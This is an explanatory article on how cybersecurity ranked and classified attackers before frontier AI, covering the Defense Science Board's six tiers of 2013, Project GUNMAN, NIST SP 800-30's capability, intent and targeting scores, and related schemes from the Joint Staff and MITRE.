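# How cybersecurity ranked and classified attackers before frontier AI

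## Why defenders rank attackers, and what a ranking measures

Attacker classification means sorting the people, groups and states that attack computer systems or might do so. Security writers use the terms threat actor, adversary and attacker interchangeably. Some schemes rank attackers by capability into tiers. Others, called typologies, divide them into unranked kinds, usually by motive. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, published a well-known scale of six tiers. Since 2024 writers on AI security have also ranked attackers, to work out how strongly a developer must guard its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The practice is older than both and is also used in physical security. *Attacker Lists* (Shostack, 2014) includes four attackers that Robert Barnard described in a 1988 book, among them Derek,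 a 19-year-old addict.

### Choosing whom to withstand

Defenders need to rank attackers because they cannot stop all of them. In *Who is the Opponent?* (2020), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argues that designers can build certain components, such as cryptography, to resist all reasonable adversaries, but protecting a whole system against every possible threat would leave it too expensive or unable to do its job. So engineers first have to work out who the likely opponents are, what they can do and what they want. Anderson adds that they should also establish how certain that assessment is and how it might change over the system's lifetime.

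The result is a threat model, a statement of whom and what the defender worries about. Typical answers in Shostack's *Helpful Tools* (2014) include someone with an ordinary user's access to the machine, someone with physical access to the site, and a network attacker who writes new software instead of using what is available. Every threat model leaves some attackers out. Eric Rescorla's *The Internet Threat Model* explains that designers of Internet security protocols typically assume the computers at both ends of a connection are secure, because protecting a conversation when the attacker controls one end is extraordinarily difficult and perhaps impossible. They therefore leave it to others to deal with an intruder who has already taken over a user's laptop.

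Nuclear regulators have made this choice a formal procedure. A design basis threat describes the adversaries that a nuclear facility must withstand, and the IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) explains how a state should write one. Government agencies pool their intelligence, discard whatever is not credible, and describe the adversaries that remain. The regulator passes the description to the plant's operator, who turns it into attack scenarios and designs defences to meet them. The description deliberately omits some threats, which the IAEA calls "beyond the design basis". The state has to plan for these itself, with the operator assisting. Cost, politics and the public's perception of risk also influence the decision, so the finished document reflects both an estimate of the adversary and a settlement about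 who pays for which defence. A design basis threat can also vary with the attacker's aim. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has one for sabotage and another for the theft of material usable in a nuclear device.

European law applies the same idea to commercial technology, though much more coarsely. The current text of the EU's Cybersecurity Act (European Union, 2025) provides three assurance levels for certified products and services. At the "basic" level, evaluators need only review the technical documentation, and some manufacturers may assess themselves. The "substantial" level is for resisting "actors with limited skills and resources", and evaluators must check for publicly known vulnerabilities and test that the security functions work. The "high" level concerns state-of-the-art attacks by actors with "significant skills and resources", and evaluators must also carry out penetration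 testing, in which specialists attack the product. The type of attacker assumed at each level thus determines which tests a manufacturer has to pass. However, the article on assurance levels does not define the difference between limited and significant skills, and each certification scheme has to supply the detailed requirements. The Act is under revision. The European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* summarises the proposal, and Tar (2026), in *EU cybersecurity rules compromise expected in early June*, reported that member states would continue negotiating it under Ireland's presidency of the Council.

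### Basic vocabulary

Most schemes use the same few terms, but the meanings vary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns readers of its *Glossary* not to treat the definitions it has collected as "official" or "preferred" for any particular field. The following definitions are common enough to use here.

- A *threat* is any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) counts accidents too: a hostile flood of traffic, a malicious administrator, an honest mistake or a power failure can each knock the same server offline. Attacker classifications deal mainly with the deliberate cases.
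- A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker could use, whether in software or in the procedures around it. An example is a web form that passes whatever a visitor types straight into the company's database.
- An *exploit* is the code or technique that takes advantage of the weakness. With that web form, it is a line of text that the database will run as a command, a trick that programmers call SQL injection.
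- A *zero-day* is a flaw unknown to the software's vendor, so that no patch exists when someone exploits it. An intelligence agency that discovers a hole in a popular browser and keeps quiet about it has a zero-day. Glossaries vary on the point of secrecy: the NIST entry *zero day attack* has "previously unknown", while a definition in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* has "unknown or undisclosed".
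- A *supply chain attack* reaches a target by way of the hardware, software or services that it obtains from others. American agents, Anderson writes, have intercepted routers on their way to foreign customers, added surveillance implants, put the factory seals back and sent the boxes on.
- An *insider* is someone with authorised access who misuses it or causes harm by mistake. A bank's own staff are the main threat to its bookkeeping system, according to Anderson's *What Is Security Engineering?* (2008); banks dismiss about one percent of their employees each year, mostly for petty dishonesty.

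### Capability, intent and targeting

Three more terms describe the attacker. Capability is what an attacker is able to do, intent is what it wants to do, and targeting is how specifically it picks its victims. NIST has assessors weigh all three when they estimate how likely an attack is. The type of threat, such as "adversary", is a label that can't be scored, but assessors use it to identify which characteristics to score, in this case capability, intent and targeting. Other bodies use different sets of terms. The IAEA describes an adversary by motivation, intent and capabilities, which separates the reason for an attack, such as money or a grudge, from its object, such as theft or sabotage. MITRE (2021), a non-profit that does research for the US government, has used intent, capability and opportunity.

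An attack on Belgacom, Belgium's main telephone company, shows why a defender needs to know more than an attacker's capability. In 2010 and 2011, by Anderson's account, the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ identified three of the company's key technical staff and took over their computers when they visited sites such as LinkedIn. It then used their privileges to reach dozens of servers and the core routers. The attack combined high capability with very narrow targeting. Anderson reports that many people were surprised that one member of NATO and the European Union would attack another's critical infrastructure. That surprise was about intent, so even an accurate scale of capability would have been little help to a Belgian defender who had ruled the British out as an enemy. The better clue was what Belgacom had to offer, which included roaming traffic from many foreign networks and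 the European Commission's telephone system.

The three attributes also change once the defender acts. NIST calls this threat shifting. An attacker faced with a new safeguard may wait, choose a softer target, change method or, if the prize is large enough, put in more resources. A tier is therefore a poor predictor of who will attack whom, and an assessment goes out of date as both sides change.

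### Scales, typologies, names and difficulty scores

People use "classifying attackers" for any of four different products, and mistaking one for another causes a lot of confusion.

If each tier on a capability scale can do whatever the tiers below it can, a defence that holds against the fourth tier should also hold against the second, and a customer or regulator can write "withstands tier four" into a contract. A typology of motives does not support this inference. Anderson sorts attackers into governments acting for reasons of state, criminals after money, researchers who hunt for vulnerabilities, and people with personal reasons, such as bullies and stalkers. A stalker does not rank below a fraudster, because he may be a former partner who knows the victim's passwords, and defences against card fraud would not stop him. Readers still tend to treat such lists as rankings with governments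 at the top, even though governments themselves, as Anderson points out, differ greatly in scale, objectives and capability.

A list of named groups serves a third purpose, which is to record who appears to have done what. ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' techniques, contains many such names. MITRE's *The ATT&CK Specification* equates its "group" with what analysts elsewhere call an intrusion set, a cluster of behaviour and resources that they believe to be the work of one organisation. OASIS Open's *STIX v2.1* (2021), a standard format for exchanging information about attacks, allows analysts to add new activity to an intrusion set while the people behind it remain unknown. A group's name may therefore not be linked to any identified person or state, and it carries no rank.

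The fourth product is a score for the difficulty of an attack. It resembles the rating on a safe, which is the number of minutes the door should hold against a burglar with given tools, regardless of who the burglar is.

One record can hold several of these, provided that they stay in separate fields. OASIS Open gives an example entry for an invented gang, "Evil Org". The entry lists the gang's name, two aliases, its type (a crime syndicate), its main motive (the organisation's gain), its sophistication ("advanced") and its resource level (that of a team). An analyst could change any of the other fields without changing the name. The entry rightly has no field for how hard it is to break into a particular product, because that depends on the product.

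### Actor, operation and attack

Schemes also differ in what they classify. Some classify an actor, meaning a person, group or state with all its resources. Others classify a single operation, meaning one campaign or intrusion with the tools and people the actor committed to it. Still others classify the attack that a product resists, regardless of who might carry it out. Most of the bad inferences in this field come from switching between these units without noticing.

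Judging an attacker's ability from a single operation is common, but it can lead defenders to underestimate the attacker. In the Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* (2017), Ben Buchanan argues that capable actors have good reason to use the least sophisticated tool that works. Public tools save money and training, make it harder to tell who is responsible, and can be discovered without exposing anything the actor needs for other missions. His main example is the Equation Group, which was very probably a division of the US National Security Agency. Its operators could plant malicious code in the firmware of hard drives, where it survived a complete wipe of the disk, yet researchers believe they used this method only five times. An investigator who saw only the group's other operations might have ranked it well below its real ability, because an operation shows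 only the minimum that an actor can do. It is also unsafe to infer a particular culprit from an advanced attack. *The Sophistication Criterion For Attribution* (Guitton and Korzak, 2013) cautions that sophistication may not be enough to establish where an attack came from.

The reverse mistake is to assume that a sophisticated actor will run a sophisticated operation. A company that learns that a state is interested in it may conclude that only extraordinary defences will help, when the state's operators would begin with stolen passwords and unpatched servers, as other attackers do. Buchanan thinks basic measures would stop a significant number of the threats that even governments face.

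A third mistake is to treat a product's rating as a measure of how safe the surrounding system is. Before 2013, mail to Google or Yahoo might be encrypted on its way to the company's front end, then move unencrypted between the company's own data centres. British and American intelligence collected it there in a programme codenamed Muscular, which Anderson describes. The agencies did not need to break the encryption on the first leg, even though it could have earned the highest rating for difficulty.

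### Four questions for any scheme

These distinctions reduce to four questions, and they make it possible to compare schemes that governments, companies and academics built for quite different purposes.

1. What unit does it classify? The answer should be an actor, an operation or an attack, and a scheme whose definitions slide between them will give different results to different users.

2. On how many dimensions? A single rank is easy to write into a requirement, but it has to squeeze skill, money, patience and access into one number. Insiders fit badly. Edward Snowden, a system administrator working for the NSA, reportedly carried more than 50,000 classified documents out of a facility in Hawaii on a memory stick. He needed no zero-day and no large team, because he had access, and a scale of technical skill gives that no weight.

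3. On what evidence? Much of the public record comes from victims and security firms, and both have an interest in a formidable enemy. In 2015 the British telecommunications company TalkTalk called one breach "sophisticated and coordinated" and another the result of a "significant and sustained" attack. The intruders in at least one of its breaches reportedly got in by SQL injection, which basic precautions block, and police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old. As the Belfer Center paper notes, such language spares a company embarrassment and can strengthen an insurance claim. At the other end of the range the record is thin because the best attackers stay hidden. The operators of one toolkit, Project Sauron, went at least five years without public detection. NIST itself concedes that risk assessments are often not precise instruments of measurement and depend on the skill and judgement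 of whoever makes them.

4. For what decision? A regulator fixing the tests for a product can work with two or three broad levels and no names at all. An analyst trying to link last week's intrusion to an earlier one needs names and habits, and has little use for a tier. A scheme that serves one of them well may be useless to the other.

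## The Defense Science Board's six tiers of 2013

In May 2011 William Lynn, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked the Defense Science Board how well American military systems would hold up under cyber attack and how his department could measure it. The year before, he had disclosed in *Foreign Affairs* that an infected flash drive had compromised classified military networks in 2008. The Board's 24-member task force spent 18 months on the study and heard more than 50 briefings from defence and intelligence officials, companies, academics and the national laboratories. *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) presented its conclusions and was addressed to the under secretary responsible for acquiring weapons. The Board only advises, so publication did not make these conclusions official policy.

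The task force concluded that the United States could not be confident its critical systems would work under attack from a "full spectrum" adversary, one that combines cyber attack with all its other military and intelligence capabilities. Few attackers are nearly that strong. To discuss the rest as well, the task force ranked attackers in six tiers by skill and resources.

### The tiers and their price

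| Tier | Attackers | The task force's example |
|---|---|---|
| I | People who rely on others for the malicious code, the means of delivering it and the plan of attack | Phishing: malicious code in an email from an unknown source |
| II | More experienced people who can build their own tools for publicly known flaws | Spear-phishing: malicious code in an email that seems to come from someone the victim knows |
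| III | People who find and use unknown malicious code, install rootkits, and steal data from executives and other key users to sell to criminals | None |
| IV | Organised, well-funded teams of professionals, criminal or state, who discover new flaws and write exploits for them | The Flame virus; the malware behind Operation Buckshot Yankee |
| V | States that plant flaws in commercial products during design or manufacture, or in the supply chain | Tampered hardware (given for V and VI together) |
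| VI | States that combine cyber attack with their other military and intelligence capabilities, and can do so at scale | Tampered hardware, including Project GUNMAN |

A rootkit, in the third row, is software that hijacks other programs' requests to the operating system.

The tiers fall into pairs according to what attackers do with vulnerabilities. Attackers in Tiers I and II use known vulnerabilities, those in Tiers III and IV can discover new ones, and those in Tiers V and VI can create them in systems that are otherwise well protected. For example, a Tier I attacker could break into a hospital's unpatched server with a purchased exploit. The vendor's patch would stop that attack, but not one by a Tier IV team that had found a zero-day in the same software. A Tier V state would try to plant a vulnerability in the server before it reached the hospital.

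The task force was slightly inconsistent about where the first pair ends. Its chapter on the threat opens by dividing attackers into those who depend on others' code, those who write their own tools, and those who create vulnerabilities, which puts Tier II in the middle group. The pairs are more useful to a defender, because patching a known flaw works against a Tier II attacker no matter who wrote the tools.

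The Board drew the tiers as a pyramid that narrows towards the top, where there are fewer attackers, and put a nominal dollar figure beside each tier. The figure is the investment needed to operate at that tier, not the cost of a single operation. The task force describes Tiers V and VI as requiring billions of dollars and years of work. At the low end, it reports that attack toolkits sold on web forums and the black market for $40 to $4,000, and that almost anyone could use one to exploit a known flaw that the victim had not fixed. A company can't rule out a Tier V attack just because nobody would spend billions to rob it, since a state that has already made the investment may find one more operation quite cheap.

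The examples fit the definitions loosely because the definitions classify attackers, while the examples include an email technique and a piece of software. Spear-phishing differs from phishing in using knowledge of the victim, whereas Tier II differs from Tier I in the ability to build tools. A fraudster who sends purchased malware under the name of the victim's boss is therefore Tier I by the definition but Tier II by the example. The task force put Flame, which had come to light in 2012, in Tier IV because software so complex had most likely needed a well-funded professional team. Buckshot Yankee was the Pentagon's code name for its response to the flash-drive compromise of 2008. The task force rated that attack by the complexity of its malware, although it began with someone simply plugging in a drive.

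### Project GUNMAN

The fullest example comes from the Cold War. Between 1976 and 1984, the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad received sixteen bugged IBM Selectric typewriters. Soviet technicians had replaced one part, the comb support bar, with a copy that looked the same but contained electronics. The device detected nearly every keystroke and sent the text, unencrypted, to a nearby listening post. It transmitted in bursts to evade American bug-detection equipment, and it used parts of the typewriter as its antenna and power supply.

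The Soviets had unfettered access to the machines at customs checkpoints and inserted the devices there. The designers had made the part easy to fit and maintain. The Soviets' habit of planting microphones also helped hide this different kind of bug, because American security staff expected microphones. The Soviets had planted so many in the new embassy building, begun in 1979, that the United States eventually rejected it.

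The Americans learned of the operation from a friendly intelligence service that had suffered a similar attack. Even with that tip, recovering the typewriters and finding the device took several months. About 25 National Security Agency engineers worked six days a week and used X-rays. When they found an anomaly, they first debated whether the Soviets had put it there or IBM had added memory circuits.

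The attackers had created the vulnerability themselves, so there was no error by IBM for a patch to correct. The task force thought a modern version of the attack was very feasible. An attacker could replace the silicon inside a chip's packaging with a doctored piece. The chip would pass every test and work normally until a trigger arrived, such as a particular set of coordinates or an aircraft's speed. It could then destroy itself, return wrong results or leak information. The Defense Science Board's later *Task Force on Cyber Supply Chain* pointed out that weapons typically keep the same configuration for very long periods, so a compromised component can give an attacker access for just as long.

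### Why a strong attacker can look weak

The task force cautioned that capable attackers use the least sophisticated technique that will achieve their objective and hide among ordinary attacks. Buchanan later developed this point. A phishing email sent to an arms manufacturer may therefore come from a teenager or from a Tier VI state, and a company that has seen only phishing for a year cannot rule out that a state is interested in it.

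The task force's evidence came from exercises in which small teams of the department's testers, using tools that anyone could download, disrupted military units so badly that the organisers typically had to restart the exercise without the intrusion. This is good evidence that simple techniques would have sufficed against those networks in 2012, but not evidence of what foreign services were using. A later section uses breach data to examine how often state groups rely on simple techniques.

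States may also work through proxies, which can give a middle-tier group higher-tier capabilities. The task force thought this especially likely in countries that separate government from business less strictly than the United States does. A contractor might rob banks with his own tools one week and attack a ministry's target with the ministry's tools the next, moving to a higher tier without becoming more skilled.

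The boundary between Tiers V and VI is largely a matter of scale. The task force allowed that full-spectrum methods might defeat almost any target given enough time, but such operations are slow and expensive. A Tier VI organisation has the money, people and equipment to run many of them at once. A victim cannot observe this from a single intrusion, so telling the two tiers apart depends on intelligence about the whole organisation. The task force discusses GUNMAN, for example, as a Tier V–VI threat and captions the picture Tier VI, but tampering with a product on its way to the customer fits the definition of Tier V, and sixteen typewriters in two buildings do not by themselves establish scale.

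### From tiers to deterrence

The task force treated risk as a function of the threat, the vulnerability of the system and the consequences of losing it. It found no credible way to eliminate any of the three, so it prescribed a different mix of measures for each pair of tiers.

Ordinary defence can work against Tiers I and II if people carry it out properly. The task force wanted something like a building code for military networks: minimum standards, audits, automated maintenance, and firewalls around old systems that nobody could keep up to date. Closing known holes is not enough against Tiers III and IV, because those attackers will bring new ones. The department also needed "consequence management", which means limiting the damage and recovering after an attacker gets in. The task force thought two of the most useful things to measure were the average time to detect a successful attack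 and the time to restore a lost system.

Full defence against Tiers V and VI was impossible, so deterrence had to be part of the strategy. The task force proposed a range of responses, from cyber attack and protected conventional weapons up to nuclear weapons as the last resort. These weapons would have to survive the attack they were meant to deter, so the task force proposed separating a small conventional force from the rest, for instance 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds, and protecting it to the highest standard. Protecting this force and securing the nuclear forces would together cost more than $500 million a year and take three to five years. Better defences against low- and mid-tier attackers would cost less than $50 million a year and take 6 to 18 months.

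Deterrence needs an attacker who has something to lose and a victim who can tell who attacked. The task force believed that both conditions held at the top of the ranking, where only a few states could operate and the United States was confident of attributing an attack on an existential scale. It did not expect to deter terrorists or lone individuals, so it wanted defences against them. Capability is used here as a stand-in for having something to lose and being identifiable, but it is a less reliable one when attackers act through proxies, because attribution is harder.

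Deterrence also fits the GUNMAN example poorly, because GUNMAN was espionage and a threat to answer bugged typewriters with missile strikes would hardly be credible. The task force wrote that adversaries had for years been "sometimes detected, sometimes deflected, but almost never deterred". Its deterrence argument is about attacks that could cripple the country. For quiet theft by a Tier V or VI state, it relied more on intelligence about foreign cyber programmes, which it thought indispensable. The Americans had learned of GUNMAN through such intelligence.

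The Defense Science Board took up deterrence again in 2017. Its task force found that the threat to American critical infrastructure was outpacing efforts to reduce vulnerabilities, and expected this to continue for at least a decade. Federal News Network reported that the task force also found the traditional weapons on which deterrence relied vulnerable to cyber attack. The problem that the protected force was meant to solve therefore remained four years later.

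### Problems with the boundaries

Tier III mixes ability with motive. Its members must be skilled, and they must also steal data to sell to criminals. Motive is useful information, but including it in a scale of capability leaves some attackers without a rank. For example, four government hackers who can find new flaws and who steal documents for their own foreign ministry are too capable for Tier II, have the wrong motive for Tier III, and lack the large organisation that the task force associates with Tier IV. The lower tiers have a milder form of the same fault, as when the task force describes Tier I attackers as driven partly by a wish to brag.

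Insiders have no tier of their own. The task force lists "traitorous insiders" among the means that a hostile state might use in a full-scale war, which leaves no place for a lone insider such as Snowden. *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (2023), which also has six tiers, puts insiders in Tier 4. RAND's five levels for the theft of AI model weights, as summarised in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), group them with cybercrime syndicates at the third level. Either choice is arbitrary, because an insider's power depends on the access he already has, which is different for a cleaner and a chief engineer.

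Spies appear only at Tier VI, where the task force mentions bribery and blackmail, but a small gang can bribe a clerk for a password without billions of dollars or a government behind it. The task force assigns hardware tampering to states, starting at Tier V, yet it also reports that criminals routinely fitted modified card readers to cash machines. Modifying a card reader is far simpler than modifying a processor, so the type of technique cannot mark the boundary between tiers unless its difficulty is also considered.

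Some of these problems come from using types of attacker as shorthand for levels of ability. The six-tier model in *Evaluating the Security of Aircraft Systems* (2022) takes this further, ranging from "lone wolves" through criminals and hacktivists to intelligence agencies. Such labels are easy to apply, but a talented individual may be more capable than a badly run gang.

The boundaries between tiers also lack data. The public report supports them with a handful of examples and the judgement of the task force's members. It contains no sample of attackers sorted by tier and no test of whether two analysts would sort them alike. The task force looked in government, business and academia for measures that could predict a system's security, and found none. It also prepared classified versions of the report, so better evidence may exist out of public view. Rosenzweig (2013), in *Defense Science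 Board Report on Advanced Cyber Threats*, welcomed the study as a change from analysis that was too often "episodic and anecdotal", and listed the new tiers among its notable features.

Three years later, the Defense Science Board was still asking for data. Its *Cyber Defense Management* (2016), written by a task force that again had Lewis Von Thaer as a co-chair, considered how the department should spend its next dollar on cyber defence. The task force found that a full model for such decisions was not yet possible, partly because the data to support one did not exist. Some organisations outside the department, including Lockheed Martin and Goldman Sachs, were recording how each of their defences performed against real attacks. The task force saw no sign that the department was doing so consistently, and recommended that it start.

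The task force built the 2013 tiers to divide up a budget, which can tolerate rough boundaries. Its central practical claim was that protecting every military system against the most advanced attacks was neither feasible nor affordable. To act on that claim, an official needs to know roughly which attackers good maintenance will stop and which ones no defence can reliably stop. The strategy grouped the six tiers into three pairs, and the recommendation on network defence treated the lower two pairs together. Confusing a Tier III gang with a Tier IV one changes nothing, because both call for the same measures. This is a good argument for using the tiers in planning, but it doesn't support using them to identify an attacker or to certify that a product withstands one tier and fails at the next.

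### Threat tiers in weapons requirements

The Pentagon later wrote threat tiers into its requirements for weapons, though apparently not these six. In 2015 the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the Joint Staff, which supports the country's senior military officers, to improve those requirements because testers kept finding the same serious vulnerabilities in almost every system, too late to fix them cheaply. The current method is in the Joint Staff's *Cyber Survivability Endorsement (CSE) Implementation Guide* (2022). The Joint Staff does not list the Board's 2013 study among its annotated references, so the similarity between the two scales does not prove that one was borrowed from the other.

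The Joint Staff's scale originally had four tiers: nascent, limited, moderate and advanced. Garstka (2019) gave their definitions in conference slides. A limited actor uses public tools against easily accessible, unencrypted networks. A moderate actor has customised malware and can reach more isolated networks and briefly disrupt critical infrastructure. An advanced actor runs long, complex operations that combine several intelligence disciplines, which is close to the Board's idea of full-spectrum attack. The 2022 revision expanded the scale to five tiers, drawing on public advisories about the capabilities of particular nations. SERC's *Developmental Test and Evaluation and Cyberattack Resilient Systems* (2022) calls the top tier "extreme".

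The sponsor of a new weapon chooses the tier of the adversary it is likely to face, then combines this with three other ratings: the type of mission, the system's dependence on networks and software, and the harm a compromise would do. The four ratings together produce a risk category, which guides how strong the protections must be. In one of the Joint Staff's examples, a strategic system that faces a fifth-tier adversary falls in the highest category even though its dependence on networks and software is rated only 2. In another, an administrative support system with a dependence rating of 4 falls in category 1 because its mission, expected adversary and potential harm are all rated 1. Commercial products and good everyday practice could be enough to protect that system.

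## Scoring attackers on several attributes: NIST SP 800-30 and Sandia's threat matrix

Appendix D of NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment, Special Publication 800-30 Revision 1, scores an attacker's capability, intent and targeting separately, so an attacker can rate high on one and low on another. The Defense Science Board, a year later, placed every attacker on a single scale. A task force drawn from civilian, defence and intelligence agencies wrote the NIST guide for the federal government, and companies may use it voluntarily. It superseded NIST's *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* (2002), which NIST withdrew in the month it published Revision 1. Revision 1 carried no withdrawal notice in April 2024, but its status may have changed since then.

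### Threat sources

NIST starts with everything that could harm an information system and sorts these threat sources into four types:

- *Adversarial* sources are people, groups, organisations or states that try to exploit the target's dependence on computers and data.
- *Accidental* sources are users and administrators who make mistakes in their everyday work.
- *Structural* sources are equipment, software and environmental controls that fail, such as a worn-out disk or a broken cooling system.
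- *Environmental* sources are disasters and outages beyond the organisation's control, such as floods and power cuts.

Assessors score only adversaries for capability, intent and targeting. For the other three types, they estimate how much of the organisation's computing the event would affect. Although bombing is deliberate, NIST lists it with the environmental disasters, presumably because a bomber may have no interest in the computers.

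NIST divides the adversarial type into individuals, groups, organisations and nation-states. An individual may be an outsider, an insider, a trusted insider or a privileged insider. A group may be ad hoc or established, and an organisation may be a competitor, supplier, partner or customer. Criminals, activists and terrorists are not listed because NIST sorts adversaries by size and relation to the target, not by motive. A ransomware gang and a long-running protest movement are both established groups. Unlike the Board's tiers, the subtypes include insiders. Some people fit two subtypes, such as a supplier's engineer who also works for a foreign intelligence service, but this matters little because NIST does not score the subtypes.

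### Three scales with five steps

Each attribute has a scale running from Very Low to Very High. The top, middle and bottom steps amount to the following:

| Step | Capability | Intent | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very High (10) | Very sophisticated and well resourced; can create openings for many successful attacks, continuous and coordinated | Wants to cripple or destroy a core function from inside the organisation's systems; hides its methods only as far as its goals require | Studies the results of reconnaissance and attacks; persistently pursues one organisation through its key data, staff, suppliers or partners |
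| Moderate (5) | Has moderate skill, resources and openings, enough for several successful attacks | Wants to steal or alter particular sensitive information, or to take over or disrupt computers, from a foothold inside; tries to avoid detection | Uses public information to pursue particular valuable organisations persistently |
| Very Low (0) | Has very limited skill, resources and openings for even one successful attack | Wants to hijack, disrupt or deface systems; does not care about detection | May have no particular target |

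High scores 8 and Low scores 2. On the capability scale, the descriptions of Low and Very Low differ only in the word "very", so two assessors could easily disagree. NIST warns that experts may reach significantly different results unless each value has a clear definition or meaningful examples.

The intent scale has a different problem, because it combines what the attacker wants with how carefully it hides. Concern about detection rises up to the High level and then falls at the top, where an attacker that aims to destroy will eventually reveal itself. Theft of particular information counts as Moderate, so a spy who takes a company's most valuable designs can score 5 for intent even if the loss ruins the company. Assessors record the size of that loss separately, as impact.

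Assessors who want finer scores can use a scale from 0 to 100, which NIST divides into very unequal bands: Very Low (0 to 4), Low (5 to 20), Moderate (21 to 79), High (80 to 95) and Very High (96 to 100). Moderate takes up 59 of the 101 possible scores, so attackers who score 22 and 78 get the same label. This wide middle band reserves the extreme labels for extreme cases, but makes "Moderate" nearly useless for deciding which of two attackers deserves attention first. Attackers who score 79 and 80 get different labels, and NIST acknowledges that the choice of band for a borderline case can significantly change an organisation's priorities.

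### Two attackers scored

A company that makes aircraft engines might have two attackers. One is a foreign intelligence service that wants its turbine designs and has spent a year studying its engineers and suppliers. This attacker scores 10 for capability and 10 for targeting. It scores 5 for intent because it wants to copy information and has no wish to stop the factory.

The other is a system administrator whom the company has just dismissed. He wants to stop the factory by wiping its production system, so his intent is 10. He is pursuing one company and knows exactly which machines matter, so his targeting is at least 8. His capability is harder to score. He has little money and no team, which suggests 2, but the scale also counts opportunities, and his password still works. An assessor who knew this might reasonably give him 5.

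A single scale of capability would only rank the intelligence service far above the administrator. With separate scores, the company can see why it should cancel his password this afternoon and focus its longer-term spending on the engineers and suppliers the service has been studying.

### From attributes to likelihood

The assessor uses the scores to estimate how likely an attack is, first judging how likely the adversary is to start it within a stated period, such as six months. NIST gives no formula for turning the three attributes into this likelihood score, but asks the assessor to write down the reasons for it. It does say that adversaries would not be expected to start attacks they know are beyond their ability, attacks they expect to fail, or attacks on organisations they are not actively targeting. Taken literally, the last condition can mislead, because a criminal who scans the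 whole Internet for unpatched servers may score 0 for targeting and still break in.

The assessor next judges how likely the attack is to do harm once it has started, given the attacker's capability and the organisation's weaknesses. NIST suggests five rules for combining the two scores: take the higher, take the lower, use only the first, use only the second, or take a weighted average. Organisations may invent their own rule, provided they state it.

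Suppose the engine maker thinks the administrator is highly likely to try something, and scores initiation at 8. It has since cancelled his password and stored backups offline, so it scores the likelihood of harm at 2. (This second score is about whether any harm results, and has nothing to do with how bad the harm would be.) The severity comes in afterwards, when NIST's sample risk table combines it with likelihood. If a factory stoppage counts as High impact, because the company could no longer perform one of its main functions, the results are:

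| Rule | Calculation | Overall likelihood | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | max(8, 2) | 8 (High) | High |
| Minimum | min(8, 2) | 2 (Low) | Low |
| Average with equal weights | (8 + 2) / 2 | 5 (Moderate) | Moderate |

The same evidence about the same man can yield a high, moderate or low risk, depending on the rule the organisation chooses. NIST allows this choice because, it argues, the rule should reflect the organisation's tolerance for risk and uncertainty. That is reasonable if the organisation chooses the rule before it sees the scores, since a manager who chooses it afterwards can pick the one that gives the risk level that suits the budget.

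NIST also provides a sample table for combining the two likelihoods. Here it gives Moderate, the same as the average, but the two methods sometimes differ. In the table, an attack that is almost certain to happen but highly unlikely to do harm is rated Low, whereas averaging 10 and 0 would give 5.

None of the five suggested rules multiplies the two likelihoods, which is how probability theory would combine them. If the administrator had an 80 percent chance of trying and an attempt had a 20 percent chance of doing harm, the chance of a harmful attack would be 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 percent, which is lower than either figure. NIST describes each of its scores as a "likelihood score" that an assessor assigns from evidence, experience and judgement, and does not present the scores as probabilities.

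The uncertainty is greatest for the most capable and patient attackers. For them, NIST allows a range of assumptions, from treating an attack as certain to happen eventually to treating an attack nobody has observed as unlikely. Two careful agencies facing the same attacker could therefore start from opposite ends of the likelihood scale.

### The objection to averaging ranks

Critics of such scoring object to doing arithmetic with ranks, because an ordinal scale puts things in order without measuring the distance between them. High is above Moderate, but the definitions don't make that step equal to three units, or to the step from Low to Moderate. Mateski, Trevino and colleagues (2012), in *Cyber Threat Metrics*, quote the security specialist Andrew Jaquith, who argued that numbers assigned to subjective scores are "functionally equivalent to ratings". Writing 8 instead of "High" adds no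 information, but it makes the result look like a measurement.

Averaging can rank the same two attacks differently depending on which of NIST's two numerical scales the assessor uses. Suppose an assessor rates one attack Moderate for initiation and Very Low for harm, and rates another Low for both. On the ten-point scale, the first averages (5 + 0) / 2 = 2.5 and the second (2 + 2) / 2 = 2, so the first looks more likely. On the hundred-point scale, the assessor might give the first attack 25 and 1, which average 13, and the second 18 and 18, which average 18. The second then looks more likely, although the ratings in words are the same.

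The objection applies mainly to rules that do arithmetic on the scores, such as taking a weighted average or adding an attacker's three attributes together. The intelligence service would total 25 and the administrator 20, but that does not mean the service is a quarter more dangerous. The maximum and minimum depend only on the order of the levels, so renumbering the levels in the same order does not affect which one is selected. A lookup table also works without arithmetic, though somebody still has to justify its entries.

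NIST concedes part of this. It calls the numbers semi-quantitative, meaning that their values don't hold outside the assessment, and says that hiding subjective judgements in them makes an assessment significantly less rigorous. It also presents the tables as examples that organisations may ignore or adapt, by moving the boundaries between bands, adding examples from their own work or choosing their own rules for combining scores. NIST therefore didn't impose a false measurement on anyone, but this freedom makes results harder to compare. Two agencies may give the same attacker different scores, and NIST asks organisations to document their methods partly so that others can interpret the results.

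Mateski and colleagues thought that purely quantitative measures were a worthy goal, but that practitioners had not agreed how to reach it. Most organisations still used qualitative scales for intangible factors such as motivation and intent. Mateski and colleagues recommended several measures, including the number of attacks per month. This measure is quantitative, but it is of little use for assessing an attacker who strikes once in five years.

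### The connection with MITRE's Cyber Prep

NIST's scales resemble earlier work at MITRE. *Improving Cyber Security and Mission Assurance via Cyber Preparedness (Cyber Prep) Levels* (Bodeau, Graubart and Greene, 2009) describes five levels of threat: vandalism; theft and crime; incursion and surveillance; sabotage and espionage; and conflict or warfare. It matches each with a level of defence, from guarding the network's perimeter at the bottom to "pervasive agility" at the top, where an organisation keeps working while attackers succeed against parts of it. An organisation facing the third level must also prepare for the first two. The paper says organisations should consider an adversary's capabilities, intentions and targeting together.

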